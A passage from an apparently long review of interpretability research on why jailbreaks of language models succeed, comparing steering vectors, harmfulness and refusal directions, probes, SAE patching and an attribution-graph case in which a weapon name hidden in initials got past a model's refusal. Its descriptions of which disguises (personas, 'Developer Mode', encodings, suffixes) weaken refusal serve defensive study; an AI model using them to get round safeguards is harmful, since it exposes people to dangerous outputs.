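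A more serious problem is that each vector is the difference between a prompt the model often answers and one it refuses, so it will include the change from refusing to answering, whatever else it contains. Suppose a story works by making the request seem innocent, while a suffix works by making the model begin with an agreeable word. Both vectors would still include the change from refusing to answering, and subtracting either one could restore refusals in both cases. The transfer therefore shows that the attacks share a last stage, but they could reach it through different mechanisms.

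The results by layer fit this possibility. In Qwen's fourth layer, subtracting jailbreak vectors left between 63% and 74% of jailbreaks working, hardly better than the 77% for a random vector. The vectors became effective only in the middle layers. But this is weak evidence, because steering early layers tends to work poorly for other properties too. Ball and colleagues also report that the vectors can weaken refusal far more than random ones, so they capture something that affects whether a jailbreak succeeds.

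### A weaker impression of harm

Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks all reduce how strongly the model represents a request as harmful. To measure this, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with similar wording, and used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a harmfulness direction. Adding this direction to the activations for harmless questions could make the models refuse them.

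Activations at the end of the instruction were less similar to the harmfulness direction for successful jailbreaks than for the plain requests. This happened in every model, although the drop was small in MPT. But the size of the drop didn't predict how well an attack worked. Poems, and prompts that surround the request with unrelated tasks, produced the largest drops but weren't the most successful attacks. One persona attack succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen with a fairly small drop.

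The prompts with unrelated tasks end with a harmless task, so the activation at the last token may reflect that task more than the harmful request before it. A large drop at that token doesn't necessarily mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful.

The team then asked how much of the transfer depends on harmfulness. They removed the harmfulness part of each jailbreak vector **v** by subtracting its projection onto the harmfulness direction **h**:

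**r** = **v** − ((**v** · **h**) / ‖**h**‖²) **h**

For example, if **v** = (−3, 2) and **h** = (2, 0), the projection of **v** onto **h** is (−3, 0), and the remainder **r** is (0, 2). The remainder has no component along **h** but keeps everything else the jailbreak changed.

The last column of the table gives the results with these remainders. (For Llama 3 8B, the table uses the average of the paper's detailed results, because the paper's summary repeats the figure for Llama 3.2 3B.) In Vicuna 13B, subtracting the full vectors left 2.3% of jailbreaks working and subtracting the remainders left 48.0%, compared with 66.2% for a random vector. Harmfulness therefore accounts for about 70% of the full vectors' advantage over the random vector. The share is similar in Vicuna 7B and Llama 2, about half in Qwen and Llama 3.2, 20% in Llama 3 8B and 3% in MPT.

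Reduced harmfulness is a large part of what jailbreaks have in common in some models and a small part in others. MPT may be an exception because its harmfulness direction is a poor one. In the example Ball and colleagues give, adding the direction made MPT open with a disclaimer but still answer the harmless question.

The remainders also differ in their effects. In Vicuna 13B, the remainder from one attack based on style rules left only 10% of jailbreaks working, while the remainder from an attack that presents the request as formatted examples left 71%, slightly more than the random vector did. If all the attacks shared a second mechanism, the remainders should have had more similar effects.

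### Registering harm and complying anyway

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that earlier work often confused the two signals because of where it measured them. After the user's text, a chat model receives a few fixed tokens that mark where its own turn begins. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last of these fixed tokens. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

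Harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts can't separate the signals, because harm and refusal go together in both. The useful cases are the model's mistakes: harmful requests that it accepts, and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about "killing" the lights. For each position and layer, the team calculated

s = cos(**h**, **μ**_refused harmful) − cos(**h**, **μ**_accepted harmless)

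where **h** is now the activation for the request and each **μ** is the average for one of the ordinary groups. A positive s means that the request is closer to the refused harmful group.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless group. At the last fixed token, requests instead grouped by whether the model went on to refuse them. The first position therefore mainly encodes whether a request is harmful, and the second mainly encodes whether the model will refuse it.

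Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective, so harm may be only one cause of refusal.

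To show that the directions do different things, the team used a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, the model normally said "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction produced "No", but reversing the refusal direction didn't. This is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm and the refusal direction affects something closer to the tone of its reply.

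The team then examined three kinds of successful jailbreaks. They classified a prompt as harmful if its score at the last token of the request, averaged across all layers, was closer to the harmful group.

| Kind of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Ready-made template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

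The percentages are the share of successful jailbreaks that still registered as harmful. In both Llama models, every successful template jailbreak did, so a model can evidently register harm and still comply. Farzam and colleagues' rule allows for this, because a framing can reduce the weight on a risk without changing the risk.

Persuasion often had a different effect, especially in Llama 2, where most of the successful prompts registered as harmless. A persuasive argument may therefore change whether the model registers a request as harmful, while a template or suffix mainly prevents a request that registers as harmful from being refused. Both weaken the refusal signal, but they would need different fixes. Strengthening the model's detection of harm might help against persuasion but do little against a template when the model already registers the request as harmful.

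These findings conflict less with those of Ball and colleagues than they seem to. If a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score from 0.6 to 0.2, Ball and colleagues would record a large drop, but Zhao and colleagues would still classify the request as harmful because the score is above zero. Where the activations are measured may also matter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that activations around the end of the instruction can encode refusal, so they repeated their analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over all the prompt's tokens. The drops were smaller in every model except MPT, which suggests that some of what they first measured as harmfulness was refusal.

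Harmfulness may not be a single quantity either. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those for other harm topics, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Removing one general harmfulness direction could therefore leave a lot of topic-specific harmfulness behind, and Ball and colleagues raise the same concern about their remainders. Zhao and colleagues call their study an existence proof and say that the harmfulness and refusal signals may also be interleaved in ways they did not examine.

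### Parts of the network that refuse or agree

*JailbreakScope* looks for the common mechanism in the network's components as well as its activations. He et al. tested seven attacks on two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B and two Vicuna models. They first trained probes to distinguish harmful from safe prompts at the last token. In Llama 2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from around the tenth layer onwards.

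These probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, before the probes had become fully reliable. Results varied more in later layers. In Llama 2 7B, attacks that used nested fiction, rewriting inside another task or encoding as code were still classified as safe at the last layer. Other attacks were classified as harmful again by the last layers, and He and colleagues report that some successful jailbreaks stayed close to ordinary harmful prompts.

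They describe the probes as measuring the model's perception of harmfulness. But when they used the logit lens to match the probes' directions to vocabulary words, two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" or "Sorry" at the other. Given where the probes read the activations, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the probes may be measuring refusal. If so, jailbreaks would look safe partly because the model was about to answer them.

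To find the components involved, He and colleagues used the fact that each attention layer has many heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. They calculated how much each head's output **o** favours a word of refusal over a word of agreement:

refusal score = **o** · (**u**_Sorry − **u**_Sure)

where **u** is the vector that the model uses to score a word as its next output. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. They scaled each head's activity so that the agreement head is at 1 for safe prompts and the refusal head is at 1 for plain harmful prompts.

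| Prompts given to Llama 2 7B | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful, no jailbreak | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rewriting inside another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Encoding as code | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Nonsense suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Repeated rewriting by an attacking model | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Evolved prompts, first method | 0.02 | 0.76 |
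| Evolved prompts, second method | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He et al. conclude that every strategy suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement, but their results don't quite support this. The nonsense suffix and the repeated rewriting left the refusal head fully active and made the agreement head more active, while the evolved prompts reduced refusal and barely affected agreement. The other three attacks both suppressed refusal and strengthened agreement. The same two heads help describe all seven attacks, which favours the view that jailbreaks share one mechanism, but the attacks change them in different combinations.

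They also found that the safer a jailbreak scored on the probe, the more the heads had shifted from refusal to agreement, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. But the two measurements aren't independent, because the team chose the words for the refusal score by matching the probe's direction to the vocabulary, and then used those words to select the heads. Some correlation would be likely even if the heads had no special role in jailbreaks.

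The head scores come from dividing up the model's output arithmetically, so they don't show how the model would behave without a given head. He and colleagues similarly warn that their probes' accuracy doesn't establish that the model relies on the difference they detect when it refuses.

Tracking the whole answer showed that, for some jailbreaks, the model began by refusing and then answered anyway. In one example, the refusal head was strongly active during the opening apology, and its activity fell to a low level as the model turned to the task. Someone explaining jailbreaks from the first token alone would count such a prompt as a failed jailbreak.

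### The "toxic" and "jailbreak" concepts

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this view with two concepts. They say that jailbreaks activate a "toxic" concept in the model much as plain harmful requests do, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues. In their account, a second, "jailbreak" concept then overrides the first and makes the model comply.

The toxic concept comes from pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones at random and subtracting their activations at the last token. Singular value decomposition of these differences gives the main direction along which the two groups differ. The jailbreak concept comes from the same calculation with jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. This calculation is done separately for each attack, using 30 prompts of each kind, so the jailbreak concept can differ between attacks.

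The names come from the logit lens, by reading the top words for each direction after discarding unreadable characters. In one layer of Mistral 7B, the toxic direction from plain harmful prompts gave "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction gave "sure" and "yes" for one rewriting attack, "character" and "persona" for a role-play attack, and "decode" for Base64. For a nonsense suffix, the words included "CHANT" and "plaat", which don't name anything recognisable.

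These words complicate the claim that jailbreaks share one mechanism. "Sure" suggests a general tendency to comply, while "persona" and "decode" seem to name the strategies themselves. But an activation at the end of a prompt helps determine the next words of the answer, so "decode" may only mean that the model is about to write about decoding. The toxic label has a similar problem, since the direction built from one attack had "sure" as its top word.

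One experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing the "toxic" label, though that wasn't its purpose. There is no comparable test of the "jailbreak" label. They replaced the harmful content in 850 role-play jailbreaks with harmless content and checked whether the toxic direction still responded. It responded to 3% of the prompts in Llama 2, 7% in Llama 3, 9% in Vicuna 7B, and 81% in Mistral and Vicuna 13B. The direction therefore isn't specific to toxicity, at least in the last two models.

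The interventions work much better than the names. When the system detects a jailbreak, it adds the toxic direction and subtracts the jailbreak direction:

**h** ← **h** + δ_t **v**_t in one layer, and **h** ← **h** − δ_j **v**_j in the layer chosen for the jailbreak concept

The amounts δ are the average differences between the groups along each direction. Across five models and nine attacks, making both changes reduced the average success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding only the toxic direction lowered it to 13%, and subtracting only the jailbreak direction lowered it to 12%, so either change alone produced most of the reduction on average. For one attack on Mistral that conveys the request through indirect clues, neither change alone had any effect, but the two together stopped every attempt.

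This shows that the directions can control whether a jailbreak succeeds, but not that they represent the concepts they are named after. Subtracting the average difference in activations between jailbreaks and refused requests moves a prompt's activation back towards those of refused requests. That could restore refusal whether the difference represents fiction, general compliance or both.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether directions from one attack could detect others. On Mistral, accuracy was usually above 84%, which supports the view that the attacks share a common element. But detection was poor for the attack that uses indirect clues.

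### What the view predicts about strategy features

If the shared view is right, a feature for fiction or role-play should have no effect of its own on refusal once the shared quantities are accounted for. Let s be the strength of a strategy feature and q the model's position along the shared directions, including harmfulness and refusal. The prediction is

p(refusal | do(s), do(q)) = p(refusal | do(q))

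so changing s shouldn't matter while q stays fixed.

Suppose a story jailbreak succeeds 80% of the time, and weakening a fiction feature reduces this to 50%. The experimenter then weakens the feature again while holding the harmfulness and refusal directions at their values from the original jailbreak. If jailbreaks share one mechanism, success should return to about 80%. If it reaches only 60%, the feature also affects refusal by some route outside those directions.

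Holding the shared directions at their original values is a better test than deleting them, as long as those values leave room for the success rate to change. A model that can't refuse will comply whatever happens to the fiction feature, so after deletion the feature would seem to have no effect even if it normally mattered. The experimenter also has to include all the relevant directions. If the harmfulness direction varies by topic, as Zhao and colleagues found, an effect that passes through an omitted harmfulness direction could look like an effect of the strategy.

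Even a result of 80% wouldn't rule out a strategy concept. If the fiction feature is upstream of refusal, as an SAE feature can be, it might lower refusal by weakening the model's representation of harmfulness. Holding q fixed would then remove the feature's effect, even though the feature normally helps determine the response. The claim that strategy concepts are unnecessary also needs evidence that weakening the feature leaves harmfulness and refusal unchanged when both are free to vary.

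## The view that different attacks work in different ways

Other researchers doubt that one shared mechanism or a short list of themes can explain why jailbreaks succeed. They think the explanation depends on the kind of attack and may differ even between two prompts of the same kind. For example, Kumar and Ahuja suggest that a strategy that works for requests about violence may not work for requests about cyberattacks.

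Success rates vary. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares how often systems gave unsafe answers to plain requests and to the same requests under attack, for eleven kinds of harm. Plain requests about violent crimes drew unsafe answers 1.56% of the time, and plain requests for sexual content 20.31%. Under attack, all eleven rates were between 14.78% and 22.66%. The attacks raised the rate by 15.11 percentage points for one kind of harm and lowered it by 2.64 points for another. Which attacks work best also depends on the systems tested.

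Attacks can have different success rates even if they all work by the same mechanism. If every attack weakened the same refusal signal, some would still weaken it more than others, and some requests would start closer to the point where the model complies. Showing that attacks use separate mechanisms therefore requires evidence from inside the model.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

The most direct evidence comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), in which Kirch, Weisser and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They used 300 harmful requests, each in its plain form and in 35 versions made with different attack methods, for a total of 10,800 prompts. The methods include personas, encodings, encyclopedia articles and invented examples of earlier compliance.

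| Model | Median success rate of the methods | Best method's success rate | Kind of attack that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | Encyclopedia article |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | Unrestricted persona |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | Request for an agreeable opening |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | Amoral persona |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | Request for an agreeable opening |

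For each prompt, the team recorded the activation at the last token and averaged it over all layers. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and the team balanced the data so that half the prompts had succeeded. They trained linear probes and two kinds of nonlinear probe. A linear probe adds up evidence along one direction, while a nonlinear probe can also learn interactions between signals, such as one that matters only when another is present.

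On new prompts from familiar attacks, the probes were over 80% accurate for both Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% accurate for Qwen and Gemma. Kirch and colleagues then tested the probes on each of the ten most successful attacks in turn, after training them on the other nine. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar attack was typically below 70%, and individual probes were often less accurate than guessing. The nonlinear probes also generalized poorly. The probes did consistently better only in Ministral, which the team describes as lacking safety fine-tuning.

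A probe's failure on a new attack counts against a shared mechanism. If every jailbreak succeeded by lowering one quantity, such as the strength of the refusal signal, that quantity would be low in successful prompts whatever the attack. A probe trained on nine attacks could learn to measure it and should then work on the tenth. If the probe fails, whatever separated success from failure in the first nine attacks may not separate them in the tenth. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit "distinct, non-overlapping" features of the prompt.

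The Ministral result fits this reading if safety training creates several separate obstacles and each attack gets around a different one. A model without that training would have fewer obstacles. This is only a guess, because the study included just one such model.

Some of the held-out results also rest on few prompts. The most successful attack on Llama 3.2 worked on about 42 of 300 requests (14%). Balancing those with 42 failures gives 84 test prompts and a standard error of up to 5.5 percentage points. The other nine attacks had no more successes than that.

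The team also used the probes to change activations while the models ran, which could make harmful answers more or less likely. Changes guided by a nonlinear probe reduced harmful answers more effectively than fine-tuning the model on the same data. The probes had therefore detected something that affects compliance. But the team ran this test on 100 plain harmful requests, so it can't show that the persona attacks and the encodings work through different features.

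### What else could make a probe fail

A probe can predict whether a jailbreak will succeed without learning anything about how jailbreaks work. Kirch and colleagues describe balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset, but not within each attack. Suppose the data contain 1,000 prompts with a persona that succeeds 90% of the time and 1,000 with an encoding that succeeds 10% of the time. The set is balanced, because half of the 2,000 prompts succeed. A probe could still be right 90% of the time by recognising the two attacks and predicting success for every persona and failure for every encoding. This gives it no basis for predicting whether a poem will succeed, so its accuracy would fall on poems even if all three attacks succeeded through the same refusal signal.

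Probes can easily learn this kind of shortcut from surface wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes meant to distinguish malicious requests from benign ones had mainly learned typical ways of phrasing an instruction and words that often accompany harmful requests. Probes trained with one set of benign text were more than 99% accurate on four collections of malicious prompts, but 18% to 37% accurate on versions that controlled for these patterns. These probes predicted whether a request was malicious, not whether a jailbreak would succeed, but Kirch and colleagues' attacks have even more distinctive wording because many place every request in the same template.

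A probe can also fail because its threshold is wrong for the new attack. Suppose a probe predicts success for scores above zero. On a new attack, two failures score 1 and 2, and two successes score 3 and 4. The probe predicts success for all four, so it is only 50% accurate, even though it ranks every success above every failure. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, is 1, the highest possible value. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a wrong threshold from a probe that learned nothing relevant.

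*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that internal harmfulness scores can rank successful jailbreaks in the wrong order. It also reports that linear probes with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 on familiar data degraded much more than a tree-based classifier in some unfamiliar settings, such as Japanese prompts. Some of the information needed for a better prediction was still present, but the linear probes had not learned to use it in a way that generalized to those settings.

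Failure may also mean different things for different attacks. The judge that labelled the prompts counted refusals, vague answers and incoherent answers as failures. A model may refuse a persona prompt outright, but misread an encoded request and produce nonsense. A refusal signal would help predict the first failure but not the second. Success would then look different for personas and encodings because of whether the model could read the request, even though the refusal mechanism could be the same.

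Ball and colleagues showed that jailbreak vectors transfer between attacks, which suggests that the attacks share a refusal signal. The last token should be a good place for a probe to find this signal. But the probe may instead rely on features that identify the attack, if those predict the training labels better.

Probes do sometimes transfer to unfamiliar attacks. *BASIS* (2026) tested probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while doing a task. In Qwen3 8B, probes trained on one of six types of injection worked on the other five, with perfect AUROC and well-calibrated scores. But detecting that an injection is present may be easier than predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed, and the six injection types may resemble each other more than personas resemble encodings.

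What a probe learns depends partly on its negative examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared attacked conversations with clean twins, which matched them except for the attack. Standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual evaluation but 0.87 against the twins, in applications they had seen during training. Adding matched negatives to the training data raised the AUROC against twins to 0.98 in those applications. For jailbreaks, the equivalent would be to train on equal numbers of successes and failures of the same attack, so that detecting the attack would not help a probe predict success. If probes still transferred poorly between attacks, by both accuracy and AUROC, the case for separate mechanisms would be stronger than it is now.

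Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist and that their probes may have missed them. They use "universal" to mean simple enough for current probes to detect. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a simple shared predictor of success than against a shared mechanism.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja avoid the problem of transfer by asking what would have stopped one particular jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that a model refuses when asked plainly and a jailbreak of the same request that succeeds. The pairs come from Kirch and colleagues' dataset. LOCA then looks for a small number of changes to the jailbreak's activations that bring the refusal back:

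1. It runs both prompts and records the activations at one layer, along with the probabilities the model gives to each possible first token of its answer.
2. It pairs the jailbreak's tokens with those of the plain request, stretched or shortened to fit. The fixed tokens after the user's text match one to one.
3. For every token and every SAE feature, it estimates how much closer a patch along that feature's direction would bring the jailbreak's first-token probabilities to those of the refusal.
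4. It makes the single best change.
5. It recalculates the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(**p**_o ‖ **p**_j) = Σ p_o(y) · ln(p_o(y) / p_j(y))

where **p**_o and **p**_j are the first-token probabilities for the original request and the jailbreak, and the sum runs over all possible tokens y. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "I" (which begins a refusal) and "Sure". If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for the plain request and 0.1 and 0.9 for the jailbreak, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If a patch moves the jailbreak's probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, it falls to about 0.37.

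Trying every possible patch would take far too long, since an SAE has many thousands of features and a jailbreak can have hundreds of tokens. LOCA instead estimates the effect of each patch with

score = (∇KL · **v**) × ((**h**_o − **h**_j) · **v**)

where **h**_j is the activation for a token of the jailbreak, **h**_o is the activation for the matching token of the plain request, and **v** is the feature's direction. The gradient ∇KL describes how the divergence responds to small changes in **h**_j, so the first factor is the slope of the divergence along **v**. The second factor is how far the patch would move the activation along **v**. Their product estimates the change in the divergence, and the best patch is the one with the most negative score.

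| Possible patch | Slope along **v** | Distance moved | Estimated change in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | −0.8 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Feature B | 0.5 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Feature C | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

In this invented example, LOCA would patch A first, although C differs most between the two prompts. If A and B have overlapping effects, the slope for B might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 after that patch, reducing its estimated benefit from 0.8 to 0.16. This is why LOCA recalculates after every patch.

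The patch changes only the part of the activation along **v**, which has length 1:

**h**_j ← **h**_j − (**h**_j · **v**) **v** + (**h**_o · **v**) **v**

In the earlier toy example, the ship's-cook scene had the activation (3, 2) and the plain egg question had (0.2, 2). Patching the scene along the story direction (1, 0) gives (0.2, 2), which removes the story and leaves the cooking unchanged.

The estimates correlated fairly well with the real changes in KL divergence (a correlation of 0.81 over 28,000 patches in Llama), but they were less accurate in layer 3, the earliest layer tested.

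### About six changes in Llama

On average, LOCA needed about six patches to restore refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, 12 in Gemma 2 2B and 10 in Qwen3 8B, though in Qwen3 8B it succeeded only in fairly late layers. The study also covered Gemma 3 27B. Two earlier methods, by Lee and colleagues and by Yeo and colleagues, often failed even after 20 patches.

The earlier methods average the slopes over all tokens and choose every patch at the start. LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed either its token-by-token slopes or its recalculation, so both contribute to its advantage. The earlier methods also had a different purpose, finding features that influence refusal in general, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them for the comparison.

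The reported sample sizes are inconsistent. The caption of the main results figure gives 50 jailbreaks, but the text gives 225 eligible pairs for Llama and, for Gemma 3, 140 tested pairs out of 438 eligible ones. An earlier version of the study sampled 50 pairs, so the caption may be left over from that version. The inconsistency matters little when the gap is as large as six patches versus more than 20, but it makes the precision of the averages hard to judge. Most of the eligible pairs also come from the attacks that work best on each model, so the averages don't represent the 35 methods equally.

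The figure of six patches depends on judging refusal by the first token. This method fails when the refusal and the jailbreak answer begin with the same word, which happened in 10% of Llama's pairs and 5.5% of Gemma 2's. In one case, the jailbreak asked for several pieces of writing with Roman numerals, so the harmful answer began with "I", as a refusal does. Kumar and Ahuja also had a language model judge complete answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks. LOCA again did better than the other two methods, but only after all 20 patches. This check therefore doesn't confirm that six patches are enough to stop a full answer.

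LOCA worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired the words of the two prompts at random. They suspect that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar information about safety, so any of them can be used. If so, a patch may restore a general signal of harm from the plain request without reversing the disguise's effect on a particular word.

In early layers, LOCA mostly patched tokens in the user's text. In middle layers, its patches shifted towards punctuation and the fixed tokens after the text, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. Patching those tokens may restore refusal simply by restoring that signal. The early layers are a more promising place to look for how the disguise weakened the signal, but their features are also the hardest to interpret.

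### A case where the labels run out

Kumar and Ahuja analyze one successful jailbreak in detail. The prompt combined a claim that Llama was operating in a privileged "Developer Mode" with a question about how to acquire firearms illegally. They ran LOCA separately at layers 11 and 3, and took the meaning of each feature from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features.

| Layer | Token changed | What the feature responds to | Change in strength | KL afterwards |
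|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Name of the assistant's turn | Harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Punctuation | Requests for code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Part of a word about making things up | Generic text with no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | Name of the assistant's turn | Newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | Punctuation | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
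| 3 | A full stop | The same feature | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | End of the user's turn | Harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

The two patches at layer 11 give a readable explanation. Compared with the plain request, the jailbreak weakened a feature for harmful requests and strengthened one for harmless coding requests, and reversing both changes restored the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the prompt made the request seem like an ordinary question about code. This is plausible, since "Developer Mode" sounds like software, and more specific than saying that the jailbreak reduced harmfulness.

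The explanation is much less clear at layer 3, where none of the labels mentions a persona, a special mode or permission to ignore rules. Kumar and Ahuja take the first patch as evidence that the model considered it harmless to make up information, but they base this on the word where they applied the patch, because the feature itself has no clear pattern. They suspect they misread the final patch, because strengthening a feature for harmless questions restored the refusal.

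The attack also makes the first token a less reliable sign than usual of whether the model will refuse. In one reported failure, a Developer Mode prompt produced a refusal followed by a second, harmful answer.

A single case can't show that different attacks depend on different features. Comparing feature indices across many cases wouldn't show it either, because the Llama SAE has more than 125,000 features and some may have nearly the same meaning. A better test would apply the directions that restore refusal for one jailbreak to other jailbreaks. If attacks work in different ways, those directions should be more effective on jailbreaks that use the same attack than on those that use a different one. If they were equally effective on all attacks, LOCA would have found several descriptions of a shared mechanism.

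### A hidden word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed explanation of one jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The prompt hid the name of a weapon in the initials of other words and asked the model to assemble the name and explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote the name, began to explain, and refused at the start of the next sentence.

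The team trained a network related to an SAE, with 30 million features, to stand in for the model's MLP layers. They used it to build an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature and each link estimates how much one feature contributes to another or to the next word. The graph describes the stand-in network and is only suggestive evidence about the original model, so they tested the main conclusions from it by changing features in the original.

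When someone plainly asks how to make a weapon, features for that weapon combine with the word "make" to activate features for making it. These activate features for dangerous requests, then more general features for harmful requests, which lead the model to refuse.

The disguise interrupted this sequence in two places. At first, the model had no internal representation of the complete hidden name, because it worked out each letter separately. The name appeared only once the model had written it, so the harmful-request features had nothing to respond to before then.

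After the name appeared, features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were active, but features for making the weapon were not. Two features related to harm or refusal were only about 30% and 10% as strong as in the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the model had recognised the weapon without connecting it to the request to make one.

The team tested this by activating a feature for making the weapon at the point where the model had written the weapon's name. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Features for the weapon in general had much less effect, raising the chance of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to at most 6% at any strength the team tried. This is good evidence that the combination of the weapon and making it matters. However, the intervention was strong, with the feature set to ten times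 the strength it had later in the answer. The test shows that such a signal could trigger refusal, but not why the model didn't produce the signal itself.

Once the model had started answering, it tended to finish its sentence. Features for the start of a new sentence then helped it change course. When the team tested these features, the result depended on whether attention was allowed to change, so part of the mechanism lies in attention, which the graph doesn't trace.

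Readable features explain much of this attack, but they don't amount to a concept of the jailbreak strategy. The ones closest to the strategy extract initials from words, which is just as useful for a harmless acronym. The others concern a weapon, a request and the end of a sentence. The attack works because the model carries out these ordinary operations separately at first and connects them only later.

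The outcome also depended on small details. Replacing one of the cover words with another starting with the same letter made the model very likely to refuse shortly after it began its explanation. The strategy and the request stayed the same, so they cannot explain the difference.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe their published cases as a biased sample and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. Most jailbreaks may have less readable explanations than this one.

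### A failed attempt with a different cause of refusal

A related prompt to the same model shows how much can change within one strategy. In *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) examined a version that simply spelled out the weapon's name letter by letter, and the model refused it. They had expected this prompt to fall halfway between the plain request and the successful jailbreak, with the model closer to complying but still refusing for the usual reason.

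The graph contained features for the weapon and for harmful requests, but none specifically for making the weapon, which suggested that making it wasn't the reason for the refusal. If so, the model should also refuse a harmless question in the same form, and it did. When asked how to detect the weapon, it replied that it couldn't help create one. It answered the same question when the name was hidden in initials. Spelling out the name therefore made the model more likely to refuse, while hiding it in initials made it less likely.

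Chen and Lindsey also tested why the refusal mentioned creating the weapon when the question was about detecting it. When they strongly suppressed the features for saying the weapon's name, the features for the word "making" fell to 1% of their original strength, and the model instead refused to identify or detect people. This supports their explanation that the wording arose because the model had already begun to refuse and was choosing something harmful to name, but it doesn't explain why the refusal began.

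Most of the graph's links into the harmful-request features came from error nodes, which represent what the stand-in network fails to reproduce. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelled-out name resembles jailbreaks from the model's safety training. If so, the model may have a feature for obscured text that makes refusal more likely, much as Pan and colleagues' direction 6 does for imagined scenes. Chen and Lindsey looked for direct evidence of such a feature and found none, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

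Both prompts encode the same request, so a single concept of "encoding as a disguise" does not easily explain why one succeeded and the other failed. But in both cases, refusal is closely tied to features for harmful requests. The cases differ in what activates those features or fails to. This is compatible with different mechanisms leading to a shared final stage.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) measured how much several attacks changed the paths between features, and found that larger changes correlated with greater success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). Suppression of safety features was not significantly related to success. The paper proposes that successful attacks leave these features active, but the computation bypasses them.

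A correlation of 0.461 corresponds to about 21% of the variation in success, and the p-value implies only about 30 pairs of prompts. A bigger problem is that the attack and its comparison prompt can differ in subject. In one pair, the ordinary prompt was a request to explain gravity, while the attack moved from gravity to a harmful engineering request, so some of the change in paths could come from the change of subject. Comparing the attack with a plain version of the same harmful request that the model refused, as LOCA does, would keep the subject fixed.

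## Whether a feature's label says what the feature responds to

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. These passages show only the top of the feature's range, and it may activate weakly on thousands of others that have little in common with them. The top passages also come only from the text the researchers searched. Someone who looks for a theme in ten passages will often find one, whether or not the feature responds to it.

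Suppose a feature responds to dialogue. In a collection of jailbreaks, the ten passages that activate it most strongly might all be role-play prompts, because those contain the most dialogue, so a reader would label it "role-play jailbreak". If the passages came from novels instead, the reader would label the same feature "conversation".

### One neuron with three meanings

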